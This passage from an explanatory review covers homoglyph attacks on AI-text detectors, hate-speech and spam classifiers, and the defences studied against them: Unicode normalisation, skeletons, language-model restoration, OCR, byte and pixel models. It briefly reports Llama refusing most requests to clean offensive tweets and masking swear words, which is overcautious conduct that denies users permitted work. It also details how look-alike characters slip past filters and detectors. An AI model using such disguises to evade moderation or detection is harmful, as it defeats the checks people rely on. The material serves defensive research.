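*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) instead limits how much any single token can affect the score. In the perplexity example, treating every probability below 1/50 as 1/50 would reduce the altered text's perplexity from 10.3 to 6.8, just under the threshold of 7. Real gains were smaller; one detector caught 3.42 percentage points more of the RAID texts with altered capital letters.

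A word with mixed alphabets shows that someone altered it at some point, but it does not show who wrote the essay and should not be treated as proof of cheating. *Data interference* points out that homoglyphs are common on social media, where the look of the letters can be part of a brand or a personal identity. If a teacher has protected an assignment with homoglyphs, a student who copies the question into an honest essay also copies the look-alike letters.

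Homoglyph substitution may still make a teacher suspicious. When Wolff and Wolff opened an altered text in Google Docs, the spelling checker underlined some, but not all, of the altered words.

### Hate speech on Twitter

Boucher and colleagues used a computer to generate the homoglyphs for their test of a toxicity classifier, but people on Twitter had been using homoglyphs to evade filters for years. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu published a collection of offensive tweets containing homoglyphs in 2023 and describe it in *The Lies Characters Tell* (2025). In the 2023 study, homoglyphs lowered the F1 scores of hate-speech classifiers by 56%.

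The tweets also show how people use homoglyphs when no researcher limits how much text they can alter. In a sample of 1,000 tweets, Cooper and colleagues found 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words. In 172 of these spellings, every character was a homoglyph, which leaves a classifier no intact letters to work from. New homoglyphs appeared in the collection every year from 2009 to 2022, so a filter with a fixed list would gradually have become outdated.

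For the 2025 study, people restored the ordinary letters in 700 of the tweets. The researchers then ran four existing classifiers on both versions, choosing the two best and the two worst from their earlier tests.

| Classifier | F1, disguised | F1, restored | Recall, disguised | Recall, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 57% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 44% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 27% | 51% |
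| 4 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 16% | 78% |

F1 was between 25% and 64% lower on the disguised tweets. Classifiers 1, 2 and 4 performed about equally well on restored text, but F1 fell far more for the fourth than for the other two when the text was disguised. A filter's performance on ordinary posts is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on disguised ones. This comparison is more realistic than most because the tweets' writers chose the words and characters themselves.

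Training on disguised tweets helped greatly. When Cooper and colleagues trained the four classifiers on four fifths of the tweets and tested them on the rest, three reached an F1 of 0.87 or 0.88 on disguised text, and the other reached only 0.70. Part of the improvement must have come from learning which tweets were labelled hateful in this collection, because the scores on restored text also rose, to between 0.91 and 0.94.

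### Spam that reaches the phone

A homoglyph is useful to a spammer only if the phone network delivers it unchanged. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested this by sending messages from a Samsung phone to another Samsung and an iPhone. They sent ten messages for each combination of disguise, phone and message type, using both SMS and RCS, its internet-based successor. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact and displayed correctly on both phones, but the messaging app corrupted control characters that reverse the order of the text before sending them.

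The researchers then tested three spam-filtering apps and several classifiers on spam messages, using Boucher and colleagues' published code to add the homoglyphs. They sent the messages from a new SIM card so that the apps could not recognise the sender as a known spammer. The last column shows the results when they inserted visible spaces into typical spam words instead.

| Filter | Caught, unaltered | Caught, with homoglyphs | Caught, with spaces in words |
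|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (Android) | 89.6% | 41.2% | 47.3% |
| SMS Shield (iPhone) | 78.5% | 42.7% | 51.4% |
| VeroSMS (iPhone) | 79.3% | 40.4% | 54.8% |
| The researchers' own BERT classifier | 99.0% | 41.3% | 94.1% |

Homoglyphs worked only somewhat better than spaces against the apps. Their main benefit to a spammer would be that the message still looks normal to the recipient. The BERT classifier handled spaces well but missed most of the messages with homoglyphs, so good results on visible tricks are weak evidence that a classifier can handle homoglyphs.

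Salman and colleagues also tested seven classifiers that anyone can download, which caught between 17.6% and 70.9% of the spam with homoglyphs. Their scores on unaltered spam are hard to trust. One classifier reportedly caught 99.7% of the messages in this test, but only 68.2% of 5,000 spam messages in another part of the study. The 300 messages used here were a random sample of those 5,000, so chance can't explain the gap. The three apps' scores differ much less between the two tests.

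Real spam also has to pass the phone company's filters, which check things like the sender's identity and how many messages they send. Homoglyphs don't hide any of that, so the results apply only to filters that analyze the message text.

Training the classifiers on other kinds of altered spam protected them much less against homoglyphs than against similar visible changes. Salman and colleagues had more success running several different classifiers together and blocking a message if any one flagged it. This caught more disguised spam but also blocked more genuine messages, so they recommend stricter or looser voting rules for different kinds of traffic. Blocking a login code, for example, can lock someone out of their bank account, whereas missing an advertisement does little harm.

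## Normalising text before the model reads it

GPTZero and Pangram seem to withstand homoglyphs because they clean a text before scoring it. Developers can start with four standard Unicode tools to do the same. The normalisation forms NFC and NFKC rewrite text, mixed-script detection flags strings that combine alphabets, and the skeleton shows whether two strings look alike. These tools are better at finding a disguised character than at restoring the right one, so researchers have also tried language models and optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image.

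### Four words and four tools

NFC deals with characters that Unicode can encode in more than one way. The é in "café" may be a single code point or an e followed by a separate accent, and NFC turns the second version into the first. NFKC does the same and also replaces compatibility variants, such as full-width and mathematical letters, with ordinary ones.

Mixed-script detection uses Unicode's data files, which list the scripts that use each character. A detector flags a string if its characters have no script in common. Digits and most punctuation marks count as belonging to every script.

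The table shows what each tool does to three disguised versions of "paypal" and to сор, an ordinary Russian word for litter.

| Text | NFC | NFKC | Mixed-script detection | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pａypal (full-width ａ) | Unchanged | paypal | Not flagged | paypal |
| p𝖺ypal (mathematical 𝖺) | Unchanged | paypal | Not flagged | paypal |
| pаypal (Cyrillic а) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Flagged | paypal |
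| сор (Russian) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not flagged | cop |

NFKC repairs the first two words but leaves the Cyrillic а unchanged, and a future version of Unicode can't fix this. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* explains that the properties that control normalisation can't change once a character has been released.

Mixed-script detection catches the Cyrillic а but misses the styled letters, because full-width ａ belongs to the Latin script and mathematical letters, like digits, count as belonging to every script. A program that runs NFKC and then mixed-script detection would therefore repair or flag all three disguised words and leave the Russian one alone. It would still miss a word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, such as "ѕсоре".

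NFKC can also corrupt mathematical notation because it turns superscripts into ordinary characters. It changes 2⁷ to 27, and it would change the 1/2ⁿ in Alexander and colleagues' series question to 1/2n. A chatbot that applied NFKC to every question would get some unaltered questions wrong.

### The skeleton, step by step

The current version of Unicode Technical Standard 39, from August 2026, defines the skeleton of a string like this:

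1. Convert the string to NFD, the reverse of NFC, which splits é into an e and an accent.
2. Delete the characters that software normally doesn't display, such as the zero-width space.
3. Replace each character with its representative in the confusables list. Some characters have a representative of two or more characters, so œ becomes o and e. A character that isn't on the list stays as it is.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, in case step 3 added accented letters.

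If the string contains Hebrew or Arabic, the program first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen and replaces mirrored characters such as brackets. It can skip this step for plain English text.

The skeleton of "pаypal" is "paypal", which is also the skeleton of the ordinary word, so the program reports a match.

Giving the skeleton to the language model as a clean copy would damage ordinary text, because the list also maps some common characters to others. In a worked example in the standard, the digit 1 becomes a lowercase l, so 1337 would become l337. The list has also long mapped m to the pair rn, which gives "modem" and "modern" the same skeleton, "rnodern". These changes don't matter in a comparison, since both strings go through them. But in a copy given to the model, they would cause errors in nearly every sentence and turn any Russian into a mixture of Latin and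 Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium warns that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", meaning names such as usernames and web addresses.

The list and NFKC also map 31 characters differently, according to paultendo. For example, NFKC turns the mathematical bold 𝐈 into a capital I, the letter it represents, while the list turns it into a lowercase l, which it looks like. A developer who uses both has to decide which to apply first, because the standard doesn't specify an order.

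Skeletons can still help to repair words if a program compares them with the skeletons of dictionary entries. It could replace "pаypal" with the entry that has the same skeleton. This fails when two entries share a skeleton, as "modem" and "modern" do. paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc* describes one program that leaves out the mapping from m to rn because it caused too many false matches. The method also fails for numbers such as 1337, which have no dictionary entry.

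The confusables list, unlike the normalisation forms, can improve over time. *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026) announced "significant revisions" to it. The editors removed many lines that the skeleton procedure never used, corrected others and added part of a large backlog of public suggestions. A program that stores skeletons has to recalculate them after each update because a character's representative may change.

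### False alarms and selective repair

Mixed-script detection raises more false alarms when the program checks more text at once. If it checks a whole document, it will flag any English essay that quotes a Russian sentence. Checking one word at a time avoids this, but it still flags "IT-компания", Russian for "IT company", and names such as Toys-Я-Us. Mathematics and physics cause more false alarms, because expressions such as Δx and πr combine Greek and Latin letters.

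The standard defines several levels of strictness to reduce these errors. The Highly Restrictive level accepts Latin letters alongside Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing, which often includes them. The next level down accepts Latin with any one other widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek, presumably because those two share many letter shapes with Latin. Russian and Greek users, and anyone who writes formulas, therefore get more false alarms than most.

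A program can also test whether a word has a look-alike written entirely in another script. This would catch "ѕсоре", but the Consortium warns that it would also flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. The standard suggests using context, so that a browser could, for example, accept the Cyrillic "сігсӀе" in an address that ends in the Cyrillic .рф but warn the user if it ends in .com. The same idea would work in an essay, where "сор" is normal in a Russian sentence but suspicious in an English one.

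In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues suggest a more selective repair than the skeleton. People often mix languages in a sentence but rarely mix alphabets in a word, so software can look for mixed words and replace only the letters that don't match the rest. In "pаypal", five letters are Latin, so the software would replace only the Cyrillic а. It would leave the Cyrillic word сор unchanged, along with every 1 and m.

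This method needs a list of look-alikes, and it fails when a whole word is in the wrong alphabet. It would also corrupt some formulas. The pressure at depth h in a liquid is p = ρgh, where the Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for density. Since the list pairs ρ with p, the program would change the formula to p = pgh.

### How much survives in 40 languages

*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well look-alike characters survive these tools. It studied watermarks added to finished text to show where the text came from, rather than those a model adds as it writes. One program uses a secret key to swap some characters for look-alikes or insert invisible ones, and a second program uses the same key to check for the pattern.

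Attackers make the same kind of swap for a different reason, so the results also show which substitutes get past each tool. But a watermark benefits from having many possible substitutes for each character, because a choice among many can carry more information, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

The researchers measured the information in bits. A character with k possible forms, including the original, can carry log₂ k bits, so one with eight forms carries three. If a tool reduces those eight forms to two, one bit survives, which is a third of the capacity. They averaged this over 1,012 sentences in each of 40 language varieties, which together use 24 scripts, and gave common characters more weight. The table shows the share that survived for substitutions alone.

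| Language | NFC | NFKC | Mixed-script detection | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 59% | 94% | 47% |
| Vietnamese | 99% | 58% | 96% | 49% |
| Russian | 100% | 77% | 84% | 42% |
| Greek | 100% | 68% | 88% | 16% |

Mixed-script detection looks almost useless for English here mainly because of how the measure works. If a letter has 16 forms and four come from Cyrillic or Greek, a tool that catches all four reduces the capacity only from 4 bits to 3.6, so 90% survives. English letters have many full-width and mathematical forms, which the detector ignores. The 94% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of Cyrillic letters would go unnoticed.

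For attacks, a count of individual pairs is more useful. NFKC merged 96% of the pairs in which one character is a compatibility variant of the other, but only 7% of the pairs from different scripts. It missed some compatibility variants because the Python library used data from Unicode 14, which doesn't include newer characters. Developers who rely on an old library will have the same gap.

The skeleton left 47% of the watermark's capacity in English because the confusables list doesn't include every styled letter or unusual space. According to the standard, the list's compilers did not prioritise such variants. The full skeleton, combined with NFKC-style folding and a rule that converts every kind of space to the same character, erased the watermark in all 40 languages.

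That result doesn't mean that the combination restores the original text. A program can erase a watermark just by making all the look-alikes the same, for example by turning every 1 into an l, but to undo an attack on a mathematics question it has to recover the 1.

The tools also work unevenly across languages. NFKC left 36% to 53% of the capacity in Chinese, Japanese and the languages written in Arabic script, but 77% to 91% in South and South-East Asian scripts, which have few styled variants for it to remove. Mixed-script detection left only about 65% in that second group. It catches the many look-alikes of Indian letters that come from related scripts, such as Bengali and Tirhuta. The confusables list is sparse for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Indian scripts, so these may also have look-alikes that nobody has measured.

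The researchers simulated students pasting homework into a chatbot by applying NFC and then removing invisible characters. This erased everything hidden in invisible characters but almost none of the substitutions. A homoglyph in an assignment should therefore survive pasting even where an invisible character doesn't, though the researchers didn't test this in real programs.

### Asking a language model to restore the letters

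A language model can use the surrounding words to predict a missing letter. Cooper and colleagues tested two methods based on this on English tweets, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the indirect method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with an underscore and the model fills in the blanks. In the direct method, the model receives the disguised text and chooses which characters to replace. The prompts included up to ten worked examples.

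The researchers tested both methods on 28,746 ordinary tweets in which they had replaced words with disguised spellings from real tweets. They also tested them on the 700 real disguised tweets that people had restored by hand. The table compares each result with the undisguised version. A similarity score of 1 means the texts are identical, and the last column gives the average number of single-character changes still needed to restore the real tweets.

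| Method | Similarity, altered tweets | Similarity, real tweets | Changes still needed, real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.64 | 0.53 | 10.7 |
| NFC | 0.64 | 0.52 | 10.7 |
| NFKD | 0.62 | 0.53 | 10.8 |
| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Llama, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 | 13.0 |
| Llama, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 | 3.4 |

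NFKD makes the same replacements as NFKC but leaves accents separate. It didn't help, which makes sense because most of the look-alikes in these tweets were Cyrillic, and NFKD doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. Unidecode, a software package, converts other alphabets to Latin mainly by sound. It gets а, е and о right, but it turns a Cyrillic р into r and с into s, so a disguised "cop" becomes "sor".

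GPT-4o-mini's direct method was clearly the best, but it removed only about two thirds of the differences in the real tweets. Llama's indirect method left the real tweets further from the originals than they were before cleaning. Filling in blanks is harder when many letters are missing, and nearly impossible when a word consists entirely of homoglyphs.

The remaining errors hardly affected hate-speech detection. The four classifiers had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.69 on tweets that GPT-4o-mini had cleaned directly, at most 0.02 below their scores on the tweets that people had restored. All four scored 0.92 or 0.93 when the researchers also trained them on cleaned tweets, compared with 0.70 to 0.88 when trained and tested on disguised ones.

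Cooper and colleagues report that no classifier without further training scored above 0.52 on tweets cleaned with one of the existing tools. The scores of individual classifiers are less reliable because the table seems to list them in a different order. Three of its four rows for NFC are identical to other classifiers' rows for uncleaned text.

The language models also made errors that a fixed list of replacements wouldn't make. In a sample of 200 tweets, the indirect method left underscores in 15 of GPT-4o-mini's results and 20 of Llama's, mostly in hashtags, where people often use underscores as spaces. Both models sometimes censored swear words instead of restoring them. In one tweet, where only one letter of a swear word was disguised, Llama replaced most of the word with asterisks. This is a serious fault in a tool that prepares text for a hate-speech filter, because it can remove the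 words the filter needs.

Llama also refused some requests, usually when the worked examples contained offensive language. With one set of five examples, it refused 95.1% of the tweets, while GPT-4o-mini never refused in the same tests. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Neither method would work on mixed-language text or mathematics without changes. The indirect method would blank out every word of a Russian quotation and every π in a formula. The direct method's instruction to replace all non-Latin characters is also wrong for such text, although a better prompt could exempt characters that belong there.

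### Reading the text from an image

Boucher and colleagues also tried OCR as a defence. Their program drew the text as an image, read it back with OCR and gave the result to the language model. This discards the original code points, so a Cyrillic а nearly always comes back from an English OCR program as a Latin a. The method also removes invisible characters, which leave nothing in the image to read, and it doesn't need a list of look-alikes.

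Using OCR to normalise text has two main drawbacks. It adds computing time for every text, including the great majority that nobody has altered. OCR also makes mistakes, which can lower the language model's performance on clean text. Characters that people confuse, such as l, I and 1 or O and 0, are difficult for OCR too, and formulas with small superscripts or stacked fractions are harder for it to read than plain sentences.

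If the font lacks the substitute character, the image may show an empty box or a letter in a different style. An OCR program that expects English could also read the Russian сор as "cop", the same error the skeleton produces, so a multilingual system first has to identify the language of each passage.

Chatbots that accept images can now do the OCR themselves. In *SinoGlyphBench*, pictures helped models only slightly, but its Chinese posts used pieces of characters that look wrong on close inspection. A homoglyph that looks identical to the original character should be easier to read.

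### Would these defences restore a disguised digit?

Digits are the most important test for homework, because a chatbot often can't infer them from the rest of the question. Many scripts have their own digits, so the standard also includes mixed-number detection, which flags a string that combines digits from more than one set. The table shows how the rules apply to disguised numbers.

| Text | Number the reader sees | NFKC | Script and number checks | Skeleton |
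|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1𝟑37 (mathematical 𝟑) | 1337 | 1337 | Flagged as mixed numbers | l337 |
| 1З37 (Cyrillic letter З) | 1337 | Unchanged | Not flagged | l337 |
| 1৪37 (Bengali ৪) | 1837 | Unchanged | Flagged as mixed numbers | l837 |
| Look-alike of 3 missing from the list | 1337 | Usually unchanged | Depends on the character | No match with 1337 |

The Cyrillic letter З, substituted for the digit 3, passes both checks. The number check covers only digits, and the script check finds no conflict because the ordinary digits around the letter belong to every script. The script check would flag З if it replaced the 3 in 3x, because x is Latin. Mixed-script detection is therefore weakest on a number that stands alone, where a chatbot also has the least context.

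The Bengali character looks like an 8 but means 4. Software that replaces it with the ordinary digit of the same value would therefore give the chatbot 1437 when the student sees 1837.

The skeleton contains the right digit in the first three rows but also turns the 1 into an l. A developer could write a rule that replaces only the out-of-place character and only with a digit, but it would need exceptions because letters and digits often appear together legitimately. For example, a Russian number plate can begin with a Cyrillic О followed by digits, and that О is not a disguised zero.

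No such rule can handle a look-alike that isn't on the list. paultendo's *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt* compared pictures of characters in different fonts and found 793 missing look-alikes, 60 of which resemble a digit. A program judged the similarity, not readers, so some of these characters may be easy for a person to spot. The search predates Unicode 18.0, which may have added some of them to the list.

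A language model doesn't need the list, but it may restore the wrong digit, as ChatGPT did when it read the disguised 7 in the series question as the textbook's 1. A second language model asked to clean the question first could easily make the same mistake, and the chatbot would then receive an ordinary 1 with no sign of the change. The indirect method would be even less reliable, because it would hide the character itself, which is the model's only clue.

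OCR is the most promising defence for digits, because it depends on what the character looks like and doesn't need a list or a familiar question. If students can read the look-alike as a 7, an OCR program probably can too, but nobody has reported testing this on the altered homework questions. Alexander and colleagues don't give the code points, so it is impossible to tell whether NFKC or the confusables list would have restored the digits.

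## Tokenisers and models built to tolerate changed characters

Cleaning a text works only if the program can identify which character to put back. The alternative is a model that can read the altered text without cleaning it first. Researchers have tried to build one in four ways: training the model on altered text, varying how the tokeniser splits words during training, replacing tokens with single characters or bytes, and giving the model a picture of the text. The table shows what the model receives in each case when a Cyrillic а replaces the first a in "paypal".

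| Approach | Ordinary "paypal" | "pаypal" with Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Training on altered text | paypal | p, а, yp, al, a kind of split the model has practised |
| Varying the splits in training | paypal, but sometimes p, a, yp, al | p, а, yp, al |
| Reading characters | p, a, y, p, a, l | p, а, y, p, a, l |
| Reading bytes | 70 61 79 70 61 6C | 70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C |
| Reading an image | A picture of the word | The same picture, if the font draws both letters alike |

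### Training on altered text

Developers can swap characters in some of a model's training examples but keep the correct answers, so that the model learns to treat "pаypal" with a Cyrillic "а" like ordinary "paypal". Cooper and colleagues used this method to train their hate-speech classifiers to recognise disguised tweets. Developers can also train a separate model to turn altered text into clean text for other programs to read.

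Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) built a corrector of this kind in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*. Uzbek is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to the Latin one, and official documents often use both, sometimes in one sentence. Some letters, such as Latin and Cyrillic "a", have the same shape, so an OCR program reading a scanned page sometimes outputs the wrong one. The page still looks right, but a search for the word fails. These accidental homoglyphs damage the text in the same way as an attack. Mixed-script detection is little help because mixed text is normal in these documents.

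The test set contained 5,204 lines from real scans of engineering and computing reports. The researchers found 359 homoglyph errors in it and sorted them by hand. A single letter was wrong in 184 cases, several adjacent letters in 66, and several letters in different parts of a word in 77. In the other 32, the whole word was in the wrong alphabet.

They then wrote a program that adds similar errors to clean text. It takes look-alikes from Unicode's confusables list, favours the ones that occur most often in the scans, and produces the four types of error in the proportions found in the test set. It usually makes a random choice for each letter separately, but sometimes switches a whole word at once, because independent choices would rarely do that. The researchers trained a small version of ByT5, a Google model that reads text as bytes, on about 2.3 million pairs of damaged and clean lines.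 Training took 12 hours on one graphics card.

The table compares the corrector with a set of rules and with Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. The error rate covers every kind of OCR mistake, and a new error is a correct character that the system changed.

| System | Homoglyph errors repaired | Fall in the error rate | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7.2% | 0.5% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 7.6% | 1,132 |
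| ByT5, trained mainly on news text | 69.8% | 15.1% | 286 |
| ByT5, final version | 91.3% | 36.2% | 84 |

Qwen made many of its new errors by rewriting technical codes such as "KMK 2.01.03-19" as though they were misspelt words. The final ByT5 system limits this risk by keeping the original line whenever the model's version differs from it by more than three characters. However, a line with four swapped letters then stays damaged even if the model repaired all four. An attacker who knew the limit could easily exceed it.

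The 91.3% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers took the proportions of errors in their training data from the test set. The final version also differs from the earlier ByT5 model in several ways, including its training text and the three-character limit, so the improvement doesn't all come from more realistic errors.

The 36.2% figure is less informative about homoglyphs. If the lines average 40 characters, the test set has about 12,000 wrong characters, and the system reduced that number by more than 4,000. The 359 homoglyph errors are too few to account for that reduction, so the corrector must have repaired many other OCR mistakes too.

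### When real substitutions differ from the training ones

Training on the wrong kind of error can be worse than not correcting the text at all. Ochilov and colleagues trained two versions of a ByT5 model on the same text, changing only the kind of error they added. The version trained on homoglyph errors reduced the error rate on real scans by 15.1%, while the version trained on random visual errors raised it by 7.1%, presumably because it had learned to correct mistakes that the scans didn't contain.

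The same problem was worse for the rules, which repaired 99.3% of homoglyphs in artificial test data but only 7.2% in the real scans. The artificial errors were spread evenly over the text, while the real ones were concentrated in short words with little context. A developer who tests a defence only on errors they generated themselves could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

An attacker can also choose a look-alike that the training data never included. A byte model trained on Cyrillic swaps may learn that the bytes D0 BE can stand for an o, but it learns nothing directly about D6 85, the Armenian letter օ. It would have to infer the letter from the rest of the word, as an ordinary chatbot does. Ochilov and colleagues didn't test look-alikes that their generator left out. Salman and colleagues found that training spam classifiers on other kinds of altered spam gave them little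 protection against homoglyphs, which suggests that training on some look-alikes would help little against others.

### Varying how words split

A standard tokeniser splits a word the same way every time. If "paypal" has its own token, fragments such as "yp" rarely appear in training, and the model learns little about them. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) addresses this in byte-pair encoding by randomly skipping some of the tokeniser's merges during training, so that the same word is split differently on different passes. *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022), which adapts the idea to WordPiece, shows that such methods may leave "characteristics" whole, separate only its final s, or break it into "cha", "rac", "t", "e", "r", "istic" and "s". After training, the tokeniser returns to its usual splits, so ordinary text takes no extra tokens.

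This method trains the model on the fragments that a homoglyph leaves behind, but not on the homoglyph itself. A training sentence about payments may contain "paypal" split into p, a, yp and al, but always with a Latin a.

The published tests are old and used spelling errors instead of look-alike characters. *BPE-Dropout* reported that translation models trained on randomly split words coped better with misspelt input. *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (2020) instead chose the splits the model handled worst. On French and English text with dropped, replaced or inserted characters, the resulting model scored up to 10.4 BLEU points higher than a model with fixed splits and up to 7.1 points higher than one with random splits. (BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.) Current chatbots would probably benefit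 less, since they already read oddly split words fairly well.

### Reading characters or bytes

A model can avoid the problem of splits by reading text as individual characters or bytes. CANINE, a Google model from 2021, reads code points, so swapping one Latin a in "paypal" for a Cyrillic а changes one of the six code points. ByT5, also from 2021, reads bytes, so the same swap replaces one of the six bytes with two new ones. In both models the rest of the word stays the same, while a standard tokeniser may replace the single token for "paypal" with four unrelated ones.

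A byte model has an easier task than a model with ordinary tokens, but it still has to work out what the new bytes mean. Nothing about the byte values D0 B0 and 61 indicates that the two letters look alike.

Altıntaş and colleagues tested fourteen tokenisers, including ByT5's, on otherwise identical models. The table shows six of the tokenisers, each named after the model it comes from. The last column is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

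| Tokeniser | Right answers, unaltered | Relative loss with homoglyphs | Right answers with homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 95% | 3% | 92% |
| XGLM | 95% | 3% | 92% |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 90% | 6% | 85% |
| Qwen-3 | 95% | 11% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 14% | 80% |
| Aya | 97% | 28% | 70% |

The byte model lost about half the average of 11%, but three models with ordinary tokens lost even less: the two at the top of the table and one with the Comma tokeniser, which lost 5%. The byte model also started from a lower score, so it ended up level with the model that used Qwen-3's tokeniser. There were only 40 original questions, so the small differences don't mean much.

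Reading bytes didn't help with styled letters and similar formatting. The byte model lost 53% of its right answers, the same as the average for all fourteen models. The model with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 11%, because that tokeniser applies NFKC.

The byte model's lower starting score may be partly because it trained on less text. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, but a byte holds much less text than an ordinary token, so the byte model trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the model with Qwen-3's tokeniser trained on 411. More generally, *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte models still consistently fall short of ordinary ones in training efficiency and performance.

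These models need more computation mainly because their inputs are longer. *Word-Level Representation From Bytes For Language Modeling* (2022) gives the example of a standard test of inference whose inputs usually fit into 128 tokens but need more than 1,000 bytes. Newer models reduce the computation needed by grouping bytes before most of the processing. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) starts a new group where the next byte is hard to predict, and H-Net, the model in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to put the boundaries. Grouping may bring back part of the original weakness, because a Cyrillic letter in an English word is hard to predict and could change how the model groups the letters around it.

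Researchers usually test these newer models on HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues, where guessing scores 25%. They alter the questions by adding spaces, removing letters, repeating letters, capitalising letters at random or capitalising all of them. In the H-Net study, every byte model did better on the altered questions than a model with ordinary tokens, although none had been trained on altered text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) found the same for two byte models compared with a version of Llama 3.2.

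Byte models that do better than others on altered text can still score poorly. SpaceByte++, one of the byte models in the H-Net study, scored 54.0% on questions in capitals but only 29.3% when letters were repeated, barely above guessing. In *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), a new byte model averaged 29.00% over clean and altered questions, compared with 27.73% for a standard design. All five changes also use ordinary letters and spaces, whose bytes are common in training data, so these results don't show how the models would handle a Cyrillic letter.

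### Reading text as an image

A model that reads text as images receives the shapes that a person sees. If a font draws Latin a and Cyrillic а identically, "paypal" produces the same pixels with either letter, so the substitution can't affect the model. Unlike a system that cleans text with OCR, the model processes the image without first converting it back into characters.

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, an early model of this type. The software draws text as a long strip 16 pixels high and cuts it into square patches. In training, a quarter of the patches are hidden and the model has to reconstruct them. PIXEL withstood look-alike characters better than BERT, which had trained on the same English text. On ordinary English it did slightly worse, labelling 96.7% of words with the right part of speech, compared with 97.2% for BERT.

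Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *MIXAR*, trained an image model on eight languages and compared it with two models that use ordinary tokens: GPT-2 and MGPT-2, which they trained on the same eight languages. They replaced letters with characters from the confusables list, keeping only substitutes that looked similar in their fonts. The table shows how often each model supplied the right last word of an English passage.

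| Chance of replacing each letter | GPT-2 | MGPT-2 | MIXAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32.6% | 26.2% | 13.4% |
| 5% | 19.0% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

MIXAR's score hardly changed at 5% replacement, while the other two models lost about 40% of their correct answers. MIXAR still scored below them at that level because it had started out so much weaker, despite being almost four times their size. On a second test, with simple questions about where people are, GPT-2 still led by 23.0% to 18.6% at 10% replacement and fell behind only at 20%. An image model like MIXAR would therefore be the worse choice when an attacker has changed only a few letters.

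MIXAR fails at 50%, even though Hu and colleagues show that a fully altered passage looks almost the same as the original. The small differences probably matter because the model was trained on only one main font. A letter with a few different pixels is therefore new to it, and a slightly wider letter shifts all the text after it relative to the patch boundaries. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers used an unfamiliar font or took look-alikes from one. People can read a new font without practice, so MIXAR is still far from reading as they do. Training on many fonts might help, but the study didn't test this.

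*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) describes a different design, which draws each word as a separate image. It reports good resistance to altered letters, but its tests were based on the assumption that the alterations didn't change how the text was split into tokens. Homoglyphs normally do much of their damage by changing that split, so the tests left that damage out.

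### What image models cost

PIXEL splits the same text into more pieces than BERT does. Its 3.1 billion words of training text filled 16.8 million strips of up to 529 patches, or nearly three patches per word, while BERT uses about 1.2 tokens per English word. Training PIXEL took eight days on eight graphics cards.

Giving a model text as images can also reduce the computation it needs. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both text and images, to follow instructions given as images. With very small type and four patches combined into each token, English questions took 4.43 times fewer tokens as images than as ordinary text, and the model needed 70.5% less computation.

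The saving came with lower accuracy on some tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the original model scored 61.9% with ordinary text, and the retrained one scored 52.5% with images. When Xing and colleagues replaced 20% to 60% of the letters with similar ones, the retrained model lost fewer points than the original. But it had started closer to the 25% expected from guessing, so it had fewer points to lose. The substitutes included letters with visible accents, such as ê for e, so the test doesn't show how exact look-alikes would affect the scores.

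An image also hides differences that sometimes matter. The Russian word "сор" and the English word "cop" can look identical in an image, which is a problem for OCR too. The rest of a sentence usually shows which word is meant, but a username, file name or web address may have no context. A model given only the image can't distinguish a forged paypal.com from the real one, or explain why a program fails to find a function whose name contains a Cyrillic letter.

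Ordinary characters can become ambiguous if the image is too coarse. In MIXAR's images, 0 and o came out identical, as did q and g, because the software cut off the bottoms of the letters. Hu and colleagues therefore had to treat each pair as the same character when they scored the model's answers. This does little harm in a story, but in a mathematics problem the image would not show whether a character was a zero or a variable.
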